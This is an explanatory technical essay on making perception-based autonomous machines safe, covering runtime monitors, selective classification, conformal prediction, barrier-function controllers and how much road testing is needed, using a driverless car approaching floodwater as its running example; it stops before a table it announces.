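Low confidence is the warning sign that takes the least computation to check. The monitor raises an alarm when the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold, such as 70%. This catches low-confidence mistakes but misses confident ones, which unfamiliar input can produce. Many neural networks contain *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) shows that such networks produce arbitrarily high confidence far from their training data. If an input keeps moving in one direction, each class's score eventually follows a straight line, so the gap between the top two scores usually keeps growing. Suppose the score for shallow water exceeds the score for deep water by 1 at one distance and by 5 at a greater one (invented figures). If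 those are the only two classes, the softmax gives shallow water a probability of 73% at the first distance and 99.3% at the second, even though the input resembles the training data less.

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) that a classifier can still be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from its training data, even when training includes unusual examples. They add an extra class whose score outgrows the others as the input moves away from the training data, and prove that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

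Real images can differ only so much from the training images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) finds that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without any input. If 95% of a flood classifier's training images show dry road, that guess is "95% dry". The classifier could then confidently label an unfamiliar-looking flood "dry", and a 70% confidence threshold would accept that prediction.

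*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for input that differs from the training data. Some methods compare properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. Others use the classifier's uncertainty, or measure how far its internal values are from those it produced in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither uncertainty nor internal distance is the same as unfamiliarity, and that larger models and more data don't remove the mismatch. A puddle of borderline depth can leave a classifier uncertain even if the training data contained thousands like it. Spilled oil might produce almost the same internal values as shallow water, because the network never had to learn the difference.

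A monitor can also look for disagreement between models or sensors. If the camera's classifier reports dry road where the lidar gets no returns, at least one of them is unreliable there. The monitor misses errors they share, such as when heavy rain degrades both sensors. A disagreement also doesn't show which one to trust.

The last warning sign is a label that changes implausibly fast, such as from water to dry road and back within half a second. In Tempe, the label for Elaine Herzberg had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still about 80 metres away and could have stopped. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for lidar-based detectors that tracks the network's internal activity over several frames, because failures often develop gradually as something blocks the view or a sensor degrades. The monitor separated failures from correct results better than a matched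 monitor that read one frame at a time. But a check for changing labels would not catch a classifier that reports "dry" on every frame as the machine approaches a flood.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes three sources of error, using the example of a traffic-sign classifier built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the classifier's operating limits. The training data may not cover a rare European sign. The classifier may also fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training.

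In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested one monitor for each source on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the operating limits. The second checks whether four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, are within the range found in the training images. The third compares values from the network's last layer with those for correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data.

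| Monitor | Errors caught, of all images | Correct results rejected, of all images | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Network's internal values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. A monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20% in that column, so the first two monitors barely beat chance on these images. All three together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected so many images that the error rate among those they accepted fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits whether or not the network is right. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that reject this many correct results are not ready for safety-critical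 use.

The tests also included images with artificial weather and camera faults. In the thickest fog, the image-properties monitor caught almost all the errors, but only by rejecting 95% of the images, which in effect switched the detector off. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network's error rate rose to 38.6%, and the same monitor caught less than a sixth of the errors. The monitor of internal values missed most errors in both conditions.

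A monitor is itself a classifier, with the two values "reliable" and "unreliable", so it also misses failures and raises false alarms. When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. In an invented example, a flood classifier is unreliable on 100 of 10,000 approaches, and its monitor raises an alarm on 90% of those 100 and on 5% of the other 9,900. The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct, and it misses 10 failures.

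### Declining to answer

A *selective classifier* answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. Raising the threshold lowers its *coverage*, the share of cases it answers, and should make the remaining answers more accurate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks every correct answer above every mistake. If the classifier is right on a fraction $a$ of all cases, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

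$$\overline{\text{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

A classifier that is right on 90% of images could ideally answer only those images, decline the rest, and make no mistakes. If it had to answer 95% of the images, some of its answers would be wrong, and at best 94.7% of them would be right.

Real classifiers fall short of this for several reasons. Some images are ambiguous for any classifier, and a simple network may miss patterns that a larger one would learn. The confidence scores may rank wrong answers above right ones. Developers have limited data for setting the threshold, and training may end before the network reaches its best fit. A change in conditions widens the gap.

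Recalibration does little to help a classifier pick out its own mistakes, because it barely improves how the classifier ranks its answers by confidence. If a correction lowers every 95% confidence to 80% and every 90% to 70%, a machine that answers only the top nine tenths of images still answers the same ones. Temperature scaling can reorder cases slightly when there are more than two values. In tests on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration but left the gap to the ideal largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks narrowed the gap most. A controller that weighs the consequences of its actions still needs calibrated probabilities.

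Rabanser and Papernot also tested distorted photographs and medical images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the images differed more from the training data, the classifiers made more confident errors, so abstaining no longer left only the easy cases. This is a serious weakness for a car, where abstaining matters most in unfamiliar conditions. The analysis also counts every mistake equally, although reporting deep water as shallow is far worse than reporting shallow water as dry.

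### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

Some monitors try to predict whether the machine is about to become unsafe, because an image can be unusual without showing any danger. A billboard with a new design, for example, doesn't affect braking. Danger can also arise in familiar scenes, as when a car takes a wet bend too fast and is about to leave the road, though the bend may look like hundreds in the training data.

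*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) presents safety predictors for machines that steer directly from camera images. The predictors use the most recent images, and in some cases the controller's actions, to estimate the probability that the machine will be safe a fixed number of steps later. One design does this in a single pass. The other compresses each image into a short list of numbers, forecasts how those numbers will change, and judges whether the forecast state is safe. A correction fitted on separate data then calibrates the estimated probability.

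The tests used a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright, and a small physical car that had to stay in the right-hand lane. The table gives the share of unsafe futures that the predictors labelled safe. Each range covers eight predictors.

| System | Shortest forecast | Unsafe futures missed | Longest forecast | Unsafe futures missed |
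|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 steps | 17–29% | 180 steps | 34–54% |
| Cart and pole | 10 steps | 3–15% | 30 steps | 28–46% |
| Physical car | 30 steps | 25–41% | 90 steps | 37–48% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that separate forecasting works better over long horizons, but the evidence is mixed. On F1, a score that combines precision and recall, the best forecasting predictor clearly beat the best single-pass one for the racing car at the longest horizon (79.0 against 75.1) but only tied with it on the other two systems. When the best predictor of each type is instead chosen by how few unsafe futures it misses, the forecasting predictor missed fewer on all three systems.

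Probabilities worked better than yes-or-no labels. At the longest horizon for the cart, calibration cut one predictor's expected calibration error (ECE) from 73.9% to 0.6%. For the physical car, it cut the ECE of the same type of predictor from 28.0% to 7.5%. The method also bounds the calibration error, averaged over a group of similar predictions. These bounds held in 96–99% of tests, against a target of 95%, and averaged 4 to 9 percentage points. They are too wide for the car approaching water, because under the invented costs it should continue when the chance of deep water is below 0.28% and stop when it is above 2.6%.

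Blur and distortion in forecast images can mislead the safety classifier. Mao and colleagues make several altered copies of each image and adjust the classifier, without new labels, until it gives a consistent, confident answer for all of them. On strongly distorted racing-car forecasts, this cut the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 52.8% to 7.1%. The reduction was smaller for the physical car (18.3% to 9.2%) and for the cart (21.5% to 16.7%), and there was no reduction on a mixture of normal and distorted forecasts for the cart.

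These distortions come from the forecasting itself. Mao and colleagues expect the predicted probability to reflect greater uncertainty, and the error bounds to widen, in situations missing from the training data. This seems optimistic, since networks can still make confident predictions on unfamiliar input and the bounds come from data collected beforehand. The method also requires danger to be visible in the images, so it wouldn't help with the blocked drain.

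### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Engineers can sometimes prove that a machine is safe provided that certain assumptions hold, for instance that the brakes grip as expected and the camera's error stays within a known range. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, turn such a proof into a monitor. They first identify assumptions that are sufficient for safety, then build a calibrated monitor for each, and finally combine the monitors' outputs into one probability. If safety needs two assumptions to hold and these are independent, the combined confidence is the product

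$$M_C = M_1 \times M_2$$

If confidence is 95% in the camera and 90% in the brakes (invented figures), multiplying the two gives 85.5% confidence in both. The true value could lie between 85% and 90%, depending on how often the two assumptions fail together, so the product is off by at most 4.5 percentage points here.

Independence matters much more for backup sensors, where the machine is safe as long as one of the two works. Suppose a camera fails on 5% of trips and a radar on 10%. They fail together on 0.5% of trips if the failures are independent, but on 5%, ten times as often, if whatever disables the camera always disables the radar too.

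Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that must gather speed to climb a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. They scored each monitor by how often it gives a safe case more confidence than an unsafe one, where guessing scores 0.5. For the car, the two monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and their product scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, which had to stay within 10 to 50 metres of the pipe for the next 30 seconds, the monitors scored 0.80 and 0.66, and their product scored 0.82. A combination that learned from joint records of both monitors scored 0.92.

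The product was still overconfident by about 18 percentage points in its worst range on both systems. Penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made the average error much larger. The heavier penalty made almost no difference for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

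### Does the warning leave enough time?

An early warning has to come early enough for the whole response. If the monitor takes $t_m$ seconds to raise an alarm and the response takes another $t_r$ seconds to begin, a car at speed $v$ that brakes with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$D = v\,(t_m + t_r) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table applies this to the car approaching water. The car again brakes at 4 m/s², and the monitor takes one second, or ten frames, to raise the alarm. All the times are invented.

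| Response | Time before braking starts | Distance needed at 40 mph | Distance needed at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic braking | 0.5 s | 67 m | 23 m |
| Handing over to a driver | 3 s | 111 m | 46 m |
| Waiting for a remote helper while moving | 10 s | 237 m | 108 m |

If the water comes into view at 80 metres, only automatic braking works at 40 mph. At 20 mph, a driver could also take over in time.

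With automatic braking at 40 mph, the monitor has about 1.7 seconds to raise the alarm. Using all of it would reduce false alarms, but not by much when errors occur several in a row.

If a monitor takes one second to raise the alarm, a car travelling at 40 mph needs 67 metres to stop. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, the car can stop within the distance it can see only if it is already travelling at 33 mph or less. A monitor must therefore measure visibility and slow the car before there is any sign of water, because one that waits for the flood classifier to fail will be too late.

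### Choosing a fallback

Hodge and colleagues say that developers must decide before deployment how the machine will respond to each alert. The response can depend on how often the way ahead turns out to be impassable when there is an alarm, which a fleet's operator can count. Under the invented costs, the car should slow if the way is impassable on 1% of approaches with an alarm, and stop if it is impassable on 5%.

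Slowing does little harm if the alarm is false, and it lets the sensors scan the scene from closer range. It is dangerous when the car does nothing more, as in San Antonio, where the Waymo car slowed and then drove into the flood. On a freeway, a car that slows sharply may also be hit from behind. A safer plan is to slow the car when the classification is first in doubt, and to stop it if the doubt remains at the last point where the car can brake in time.

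Stopping keeps the car out of the water ahead but leaves it exposed to traffic and rising water. Pulling over first avoids some of that danger, but the car has to choose where to stop using the same perception that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. A Waymo car in Atlanta pulled over into a flooded car park, and the Cruise car in San Francisco pulled over with a person underneath it.

Remote helpers can recognise situations that a classifier can't, but they usually depend on the car's own cameras and a working data connection. They are most useful once the car has stopped. A storm can stop many cars at once. If 100 cars stop and ten helpers each spend three minutes per car, the last cars wait almost half an hour, possibly in the middle of a junction.

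Unlike an empty robotaxi, a car with a driver can hand over control when its cameras give no usable image, because the driver can still look through the windscreen. But someone who has stopped watching the road, like the operator in Tempe, needs time to understand the danger, and a sudden handover may lead to a worse manoeuvre than automatic braking would. The car should therefore begin to slow while it signals the driver to take over, so that a late response does less harm.

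When service is suspended, cars that haven't set out don't have to act under time pressure. Cars already on the road still have to finish their trips or find somewhere safe to wait, perhaps in the weather that caused the suspension. Suspension also depends on an early warning, and Waymo says the official alerts in Atlanta came too late.

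## What can be guaranteed about the classifier and controller together?

Some methods can guarantee in advance a limit on how often the machine will act unsafely, as long as certain assumptions hold. Measuring how many errors a monitor catches doesn't provide this guarantee by itself. One method that does is to have the classifier output a list of possible values and the controller act safely for all of them. Another is to set a limit on perception error and design a controller that is safe for any error within that limit.

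### From held-out cases to a prediction set

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's probabilities into a prediction set. Engineers need $n$ labelled cases that the classifier did not train on, and they choose an allowed error rate $\alpha$.

1. For each case, compute a score that is higher when the classifier did worse, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true value.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
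3. Use the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, compute the score that each value would have if it were true, and keep every value whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

With 99 cases and a 10% error allowance, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.93 (an invented figure). The set then includes every value to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 7%. An image with 11.4% for dry, 84.4% for shallow and 4.2% for deep produces the set {dry, shallow}, so the car can continue. An image with 3% for dry, 62% for shallow and 35% for deep produces the set {shallow, deep}, and the car stops because it must act safely for both.

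The set contains the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the old cases and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore within the cutoff. The guarantee also holds for a poor classifier, but such a classifier gives low probabilities to true values, which raises the cutoff, enlarges the sets and makes the car stop more often.

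The 90% is also an average over all collections of 99 cases that engineers might have gathered. *Perceive With Confidence* gives a formula for the coverage of a single collection. With 99 cases and a 10% allowance, the true coverage is typically between 87% and 93%, but about one collection in a hundred gives 82% or less. Engineers can guard against an unlucky collection by choosing a stricter cutoff.

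### Right 99% of the time and wrong about every flood

If 1% of approaches are impassable, a method can be right 99% of the time and still miss every impassable one. Conformal prediction doesn't prevent this. Suppose engineers hold out 999 approaches, nine of them impassable because of deep water, and allow a 1% error rate. The scores are ranked from lowest to highest, where higher is worse, and the cutoff is the 990th score. If the classifier did worst on the nine impassable approaches, their scores rank 991st to 999th, above the cutoff. The prediction sets then include the correct label in the other 990 cases but leave out deep water in all nine.

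Engineers can fix this by computing a separate cutoff for impassable water from impassable cases only. At a 1% error rate, this takes at least 99 such examples. With 98, the rule sets the cutoff at the 99th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the cutoff becomes infinite and "deep" stays in every set. If 1% of approaches are impassable, a fleet would need about 9,900 approaches to collect 99 examples.

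Even with 99 examples, the cutoff is fragile because it is the worst score among them. If the classifier gave one deep, murky flood only a 0.05% chance of being deep, the car would have to stop whenever that chance was 0.05% or more. With 999 examples, the cutoff is the 990th score from best to worst, so a few very hard floods no longer determine it.

Another advantage of a separate cutoff is that the guarantee for impassable water still holds if a storm makes floods more common without changing how they look. The overall guarantee would fail in that case. In the example above, the error rate under it would rise from 0.9% to 5% if 5% of approaches became impassable.

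### When no action is safe for every value

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* applies prediction sets to the taxiing problem, with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The network's sets can include any of the 15 states, which are combinations of offset and heading. A *shield*, a component that blocks risky actions, lists the actions that are safe enough in each state. It allows an action only if it is listed for every state in the set.

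Raising the coverage from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made failures less likely, but it also enlarged the sets, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was on the list for every state in the set. At 95% it completed more runs than a robot whose shield used a single estimate, but at the higher levels it was likely to get stuck and completed fewer. The car approaching water has the same problem if "deep" first enters its set after the last point where it can brake in time.

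The researchers prove an upper limit on the probability of failure over a whole run, but only for a robot with perfect perception. If each allowed action carries a risk of at most 10%, the limit over 30 steps is $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%, which is a weak guarantee. They leave the proof for real perception to future work. One obstacle is that the calibration images come from randomly chosen positions, while the shield changes which positions the robot reaches. They suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but have not tested whether this works.

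### Limiting expected harm

A prediction set counts every omission of the true value as one error, however much harm it does. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of different sizes. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the machine more cautious as it rises, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ the average loss on $n$ held-out cases, and $B$ the largest possible loss. Engineers choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

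$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable expected loss. The term with $B$ is what the next case would contribute if its loss were as large as possible. If the cases are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is then at most $\alpha$.

Suppose driving into impassable water has a loss of 1,000, every other outcome has a loss of zero, and the average loss per approach is limited to 1. With 1,999 held-out approaches, the extra term is 0.5, so the limit allows at most one miss among them. But if only 0.1% of approaches are impassable, a car that missed every flood would also average a loss of 1. Limiting the average loss therefore doesn't solve the problem of rare values either, unless engineers compute the average over floods alone.

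The method also requires that the loss never rises as the machine becomes more cautious. Adding the loss of 10 for a needless stop violates this requirement, because a more cautious car stops more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the engineers chose. They fix this by replacing each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. A car that always stops has a loss of 10 on every passable road, so in this example the modified method can't guarantee any limit below 10.

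Two papers study repairs with smaller drawbacks. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee follows from stability, which roughly means that adding one case doesn't change the chosen setting in a way that raises the loss. Losses that never rise as the setting becomes more cautious ensure this stability, but other combinations of loss and method might too. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) examines repairing the average loss instead of each separate loss. This gives a lower risk curve, but the rule for choosing the setting omits the allowance for the unseen case.

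### A 5% limit on sidewalks

*Passable for Whom?* (Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to a question much like the car's. The system labels photographs of sidewalks as passable, blocked or dependent on the person. The data are 8,883 answers about a shared set of 50 scenes, from 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs. A new user first answers a few questions, and the system uses the answers to adjust its predictions.

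The loss for each person is the share of all scenes that the system calls passable but the person says they could not get through. With a limit of 5%, the measured average was 3.5%. But the system was wrong for the person concerned in 13.6% of the scenes it called passable. This figure is higher because the system called only about a quarter of all scenes passable, so the same errors are divided by a smaller total.

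The limit holds on average over people, so it hides differences between groups. Among scenes called passable, the error rate was 11% for users of canes and walkers and 29% for scooter users. Calibrating a separate limit for each group would require at least $1/\alpha - 1$ people per group, or 19 when $\alpha$ is 5%, and the smaller groups had too few. The limit also applies only to new people judging the same scenes, so it doesn't cover a new street. Maia and colleagues state that the system is not a navigation safety system.

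Better predictions made the system more useful under the same limit. With eight answers from the user, the share of scenes it classified as either passable or blocked rose from 27% to 42%.

A driverless car continues on most approaches, so its error rate per approach would be almost equal to its error rate among roads it judges passable. The gap between its error rate per approach and its error rate per flood is larger. A regulator who reads "at most 1% wrong" should ask whether that means 1% of approaches, of roads judged passable, or of floods.

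### Designing for any error within a limit

Prediction sets suit quantities with only a few possible values. For a continuous quantity such as distance, engineers can bound the error and design the controller to allow for it. A *control barrier function* $h(x)$ is positive or zero when the state $x$ is safe and negative when $x$ is unsafe. The controller may choose only actions that keep $h$ from falling faster than a rate $\kappa(h)$, which shrinks to zero as the state approaches the edge of the safe region.

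The controller has only an estimate $\hat{x}$ of the state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore tighten the condition. If the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, an action $u$ must satisfy

$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u - \varepsilon\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 \lVert u \rVert) \ge -\kappa(h(\hat{x}))$$

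The terms $L_f h + L_g h\,u$ give the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ limit how fast $L_f h$, $\kappa(h)$ and $L_g h$ can vary between nearby states, so the subtracted term covers the largest effect the error could have on the condition. If the inequality holds at the estimate, the original condition holds at every state within $\varepsilon$ of it. The controller picks the allowed action closest to the one it had planned.

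Take a slow robot that can set its speed $u$ directly and must stay out of water at distance $d$. If $h = d$ and $\kappa(h) = 0.5h$, the ordinary condition is $u \le 0.5d$. At 10 metres the robot may move at 5 metres per second. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, the condition becomes $u \le 0.5(\hat{d} - 2)$, so the limit is 4 metres per second and the robot stops when the water seems to be 2 metres away. (These figures are invented.)

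The proof is only as good as $\varepsilon$. Dean and colleagues use an error limit of the form

$$\lVert e(x) \rVert \le Lr + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N_r(x)}}$$

where $N_r(x)$ is the number of training examples within distance $r$ of the state $x$, and $L$ and $\sigma$ are constants. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second part. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where the controller has the least room for error. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research usually studies average error, and that limits on every single error need more work.

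The robust controller was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that must balance. A regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and lean from camera images. From the same starting point, the Segway left the safe region under an ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside under the robust one, which assumed an error limit of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The largest error on the robust run was 0.201, slightly over that limit, so the proof did not cover the whole run. The comparison also used only one run of each controller.

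The theory assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state. This is reasonable for a camera that shows how far a machine leans, but it fails for the depth of murky water, because the same image can match several depths.

In *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023) use conformal prediction to obtain the error limit. They lay a grid over the possible states, draw many noisy sensor readings at each grid point, and compute a cutoff for the error there. The limit is the largest cutoff plus an allowance for the gaps between grid points. They demonstrate the method on a simulated model car that steers by 64 lidar beams.

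The guarantee applies to one control interval at a time. If each interval is safe with probability $1-\alpha$, then $m$ intervals are all safe with probability at least $(1-\alpha)^m$. When $\alpha$ is 1%, this lower bound is 37% for 100 intervals. To guarantee a 99% probability of safety over 100 intervals, $\alpha$ must be about 0.01%, which takes nearly 10,000 readings at every grid point. A simulator can produce that many readings, but its noise must match that of the real sensor.

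### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from the controller and work out how much perception error it can tolerate. A *perception contract* assigns a set of perceived values to each true state. It must meet two conditions: the machine stays safe whenever perception returns a value in the set, and the real network's output always falls in the set.

*Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) describes how to build a perception contract. A program learns the centre of each set from perception data. It then analyses the control software to choose a size and shape for the set that keep the machine safe, and a verification tool checks the result. Researchers have built contracts for lane keeping, and *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to aircraft that use cameras to land.

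The two conditions rest on different kinds of evidence. Engineers can prove that the machine is safe under the contract, but *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* says that they use data to check whether the network meets the contract, because the network and its dependence on the surroundings are too complex for a proof. For example, they might prove that a car stops before reaching water if it overestimates the distance by at most 5 metres, and then find that the network stays within that error on 98% of test images, which leaves the other 2% outside the proof (invented figures).

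*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) replaces the test data with a mathematical model of how the image changes as the machine moves, and uses it to compute a region that contains every state the machine could reach. The proof then depends on the image model. Such a model can describe how a known scene shifts and turns in view, but writing one for every possible flood would be much harder.

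### A robot among chairs

Unlike the shield's calibration, *Perceive With Confidence* accounts for how a controller changes where the machine goes. It does this by treating a whole room as one case. The robot's network draws boxes around obstacles, and a room's score is the smallest margin that must be added to the boxes to cover every visible obstacle from all sampled positions. Because the score reflects the worst of these positions, the robot may take any route between them.

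The researchers calibrated the method on 400 simulated rooms with up to five chairs, using 2,000 positions in each. With an allowed error rate of 15%, the margin was 0.75 metres. A standard version of conformal prediction, which averages over positions, gave a margin of 0.05 metres.

They then ran both versions in 100 new simulated rooms. The standard version had the misdetection rates described earlier, 54% with the planner's original weights and 64% with the changed ones. The room-by-room version missed no obstacles with the original weights and missed an obstacle in 2% of rooms with the changed weights. It led to no collisions with either set of weights.

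A four-legged robot repeated the test in 30 real layouts with four to eight chairs. With the room-by-room margin, it was safe in 90% of the trials, against a target of 85%. With the standard margin, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Thirty trials are too few to confirm that the robot meets the target, since one that was safe in only 80% of rooms would do at least this well about one time in eight.

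A margin of 0.75 metres could block most paths, so the robot combines views from different positions. If the enlarged boxes cover an obstacle in every view, the obstacle must lie where they overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the robot moves. The robot reached its goal only slightly less often with this method than with the others.

The experiment also shows why it is worth reserving data for calibration. When the researchers split the 400 rooms evenly between retraining the network and calibrating it, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms. When they used 300 rooms for retraining and only 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

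The obstacles stood still, and the new rooms resembled the old ones. On a road, a whole approach to water would take the place of a room and be scored by its worst frame. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% for floods would then require at least 99 recorded approaches to impassable water, however many frames each contained.

### When the conditions change

All the conformal guarantees above assume that the next case resembles the calibration cases. *Robust conformal prediction* instead assumes only a limit on how much conditions have changed. In a simple version, the limit might be that no event's probability changes by more than 0.5 percentage points. Coverage then falls by at most 0.5 points, so engineers who want 99% coverage set the cutoff for 99.5%. For impassable water, this raises the minimum number of calibration examples from 99 to 199.

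*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends robust methods for the gap between simulation and reality, which engineers can estimate by comparing the two. The guarantee holds for the next action only if the assumed limit on that gap is correct, and nobody can measure in advance how much the next storm will differ.

*Adaptive conformal prediction* needs no such limit. It adjusts the allowed error rate $\alpha_t$ after each outcome:

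$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target of 1% and a step size of 0.005, one miss cuts the allowance from 1% to about 0.5%, and 99 correct sets are needed to restore it to 1%.

This update brings the average error rate close to the target under any sequence of conditions, but only in the long run. With these settings, the average is guaranteed to be within 20 percentage points of 1% after 1,000 cases, and within 0.2 points after 100,000. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular action, so a 1% average could again consist of 99 correctly classified dry roads and one missed flood.

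*Safety-Critical Control with Uncertainty Quantification using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds the adaptive update into a barrier-function controller. It deals with unknown noise in the machine's motion, where the outcome is visible a moment later. Feedback about the depth of floodwater is much poorer, because a car gets it only by driving in.

| Method | Main assumptions | What the guarantee covers |
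|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Old and new cases are exchangeable | The next case, averaged over all values |
| Separate cutoff for floods | Old and new floods are exchangeable | The next flood |
| Conformal risk control | Exchangeable cases, and a loss that never rises with caution | Expected loss on the next case |
| *Perceive With Confidence* | Similar rooms, still obstacles and a safe planner | The whole run in the next room |
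| Barrier function with an error limit | The error stays within the limit | Every action while that is true |
| Robust conformal prediction | The change in conditions stays within a stated limit | The next case |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | The true value becomes known after each case | The long-run average only |

Most of these methods fail if a blocked drain makes the water deeper without changing how it looks. The old floods no longer represent the new one, and no margin around the image accounts for the extra depth. The adaptive method would respond only after a car had driven into the water.

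## How much testing is needed before such a machine is put into service?

A guarantee based on past floods may not hold for a new one, so developers also test the whole machine on real roads. They usually report the result in miles. Miles are a poor measure of testing for something as rare as a flood, because almost none of them include one.

### Thirty million miles for 300 floods

Suppose a driverless car meets 300 floods, independent of one another, and misses none. If its true miss rate is $p$, the probability of this clean record is $(1-p)^{300}$. Engineers find the highest miss rate that would still give such a record 5% of the time:

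$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 1\%$$

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 1%, which means that a car with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. This isn't the same as a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 1%.

If the car meets one flood per 100,000 miles (an invented figure), it has to drive 30 million miles to meet 300 floods. Fifty test cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would need more than eight years to cover that distance. Waymo says its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it could cover the distance in under two months, but that fleet is already in service. The cars also have to drive in places that flood. About a third of the 271 million driverless miles Waymo reports up to June 2026 were in Phoenix, a desert city. Three hundred cars passing the same flooded underpass in one storm would provide little more evidence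 than one car.

The test can also reject a good machine. A car with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 floods without a miss. After one miss, the test would need 473 floods in total to support the same 1% bound.

Serious crashes are also so rare that having none over a few million miles is weak evidence of safety. Over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and it estimates that a typical driver would have had about 1.2. A fleet exactly as dangerous as that driver would have had about a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's lower rate of airbag crashes in Atlanta is much better evidence, because those crashes are more common.

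### Adding what engineers already know

Developers usually know something about a machine before they start road tests. *Bayesian inference* combines what they believed before the test, the *prior*, with the test results. The prior usually has to give a probability for every possible miss rate, and engineers can seldom justify that much detail. When failures are rare, the details they assume without justification can determine the result.

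*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, assume only that engineers have some confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at or below a design goal $\varepsilon$. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. For a clean record, the least favourable prior puts good machines exactly at the goal and all others just above the limit $p$ that the test is meant to rule out. The confidence that the rate is within the limit after $n$ clean trials is then

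$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The next table shows how this applies to floods, using an invented goal of one miss in 10,000 and a limit of 1%. The column with one miss also depends on the assumption that no classifier can miss fewer than one flood in a million.

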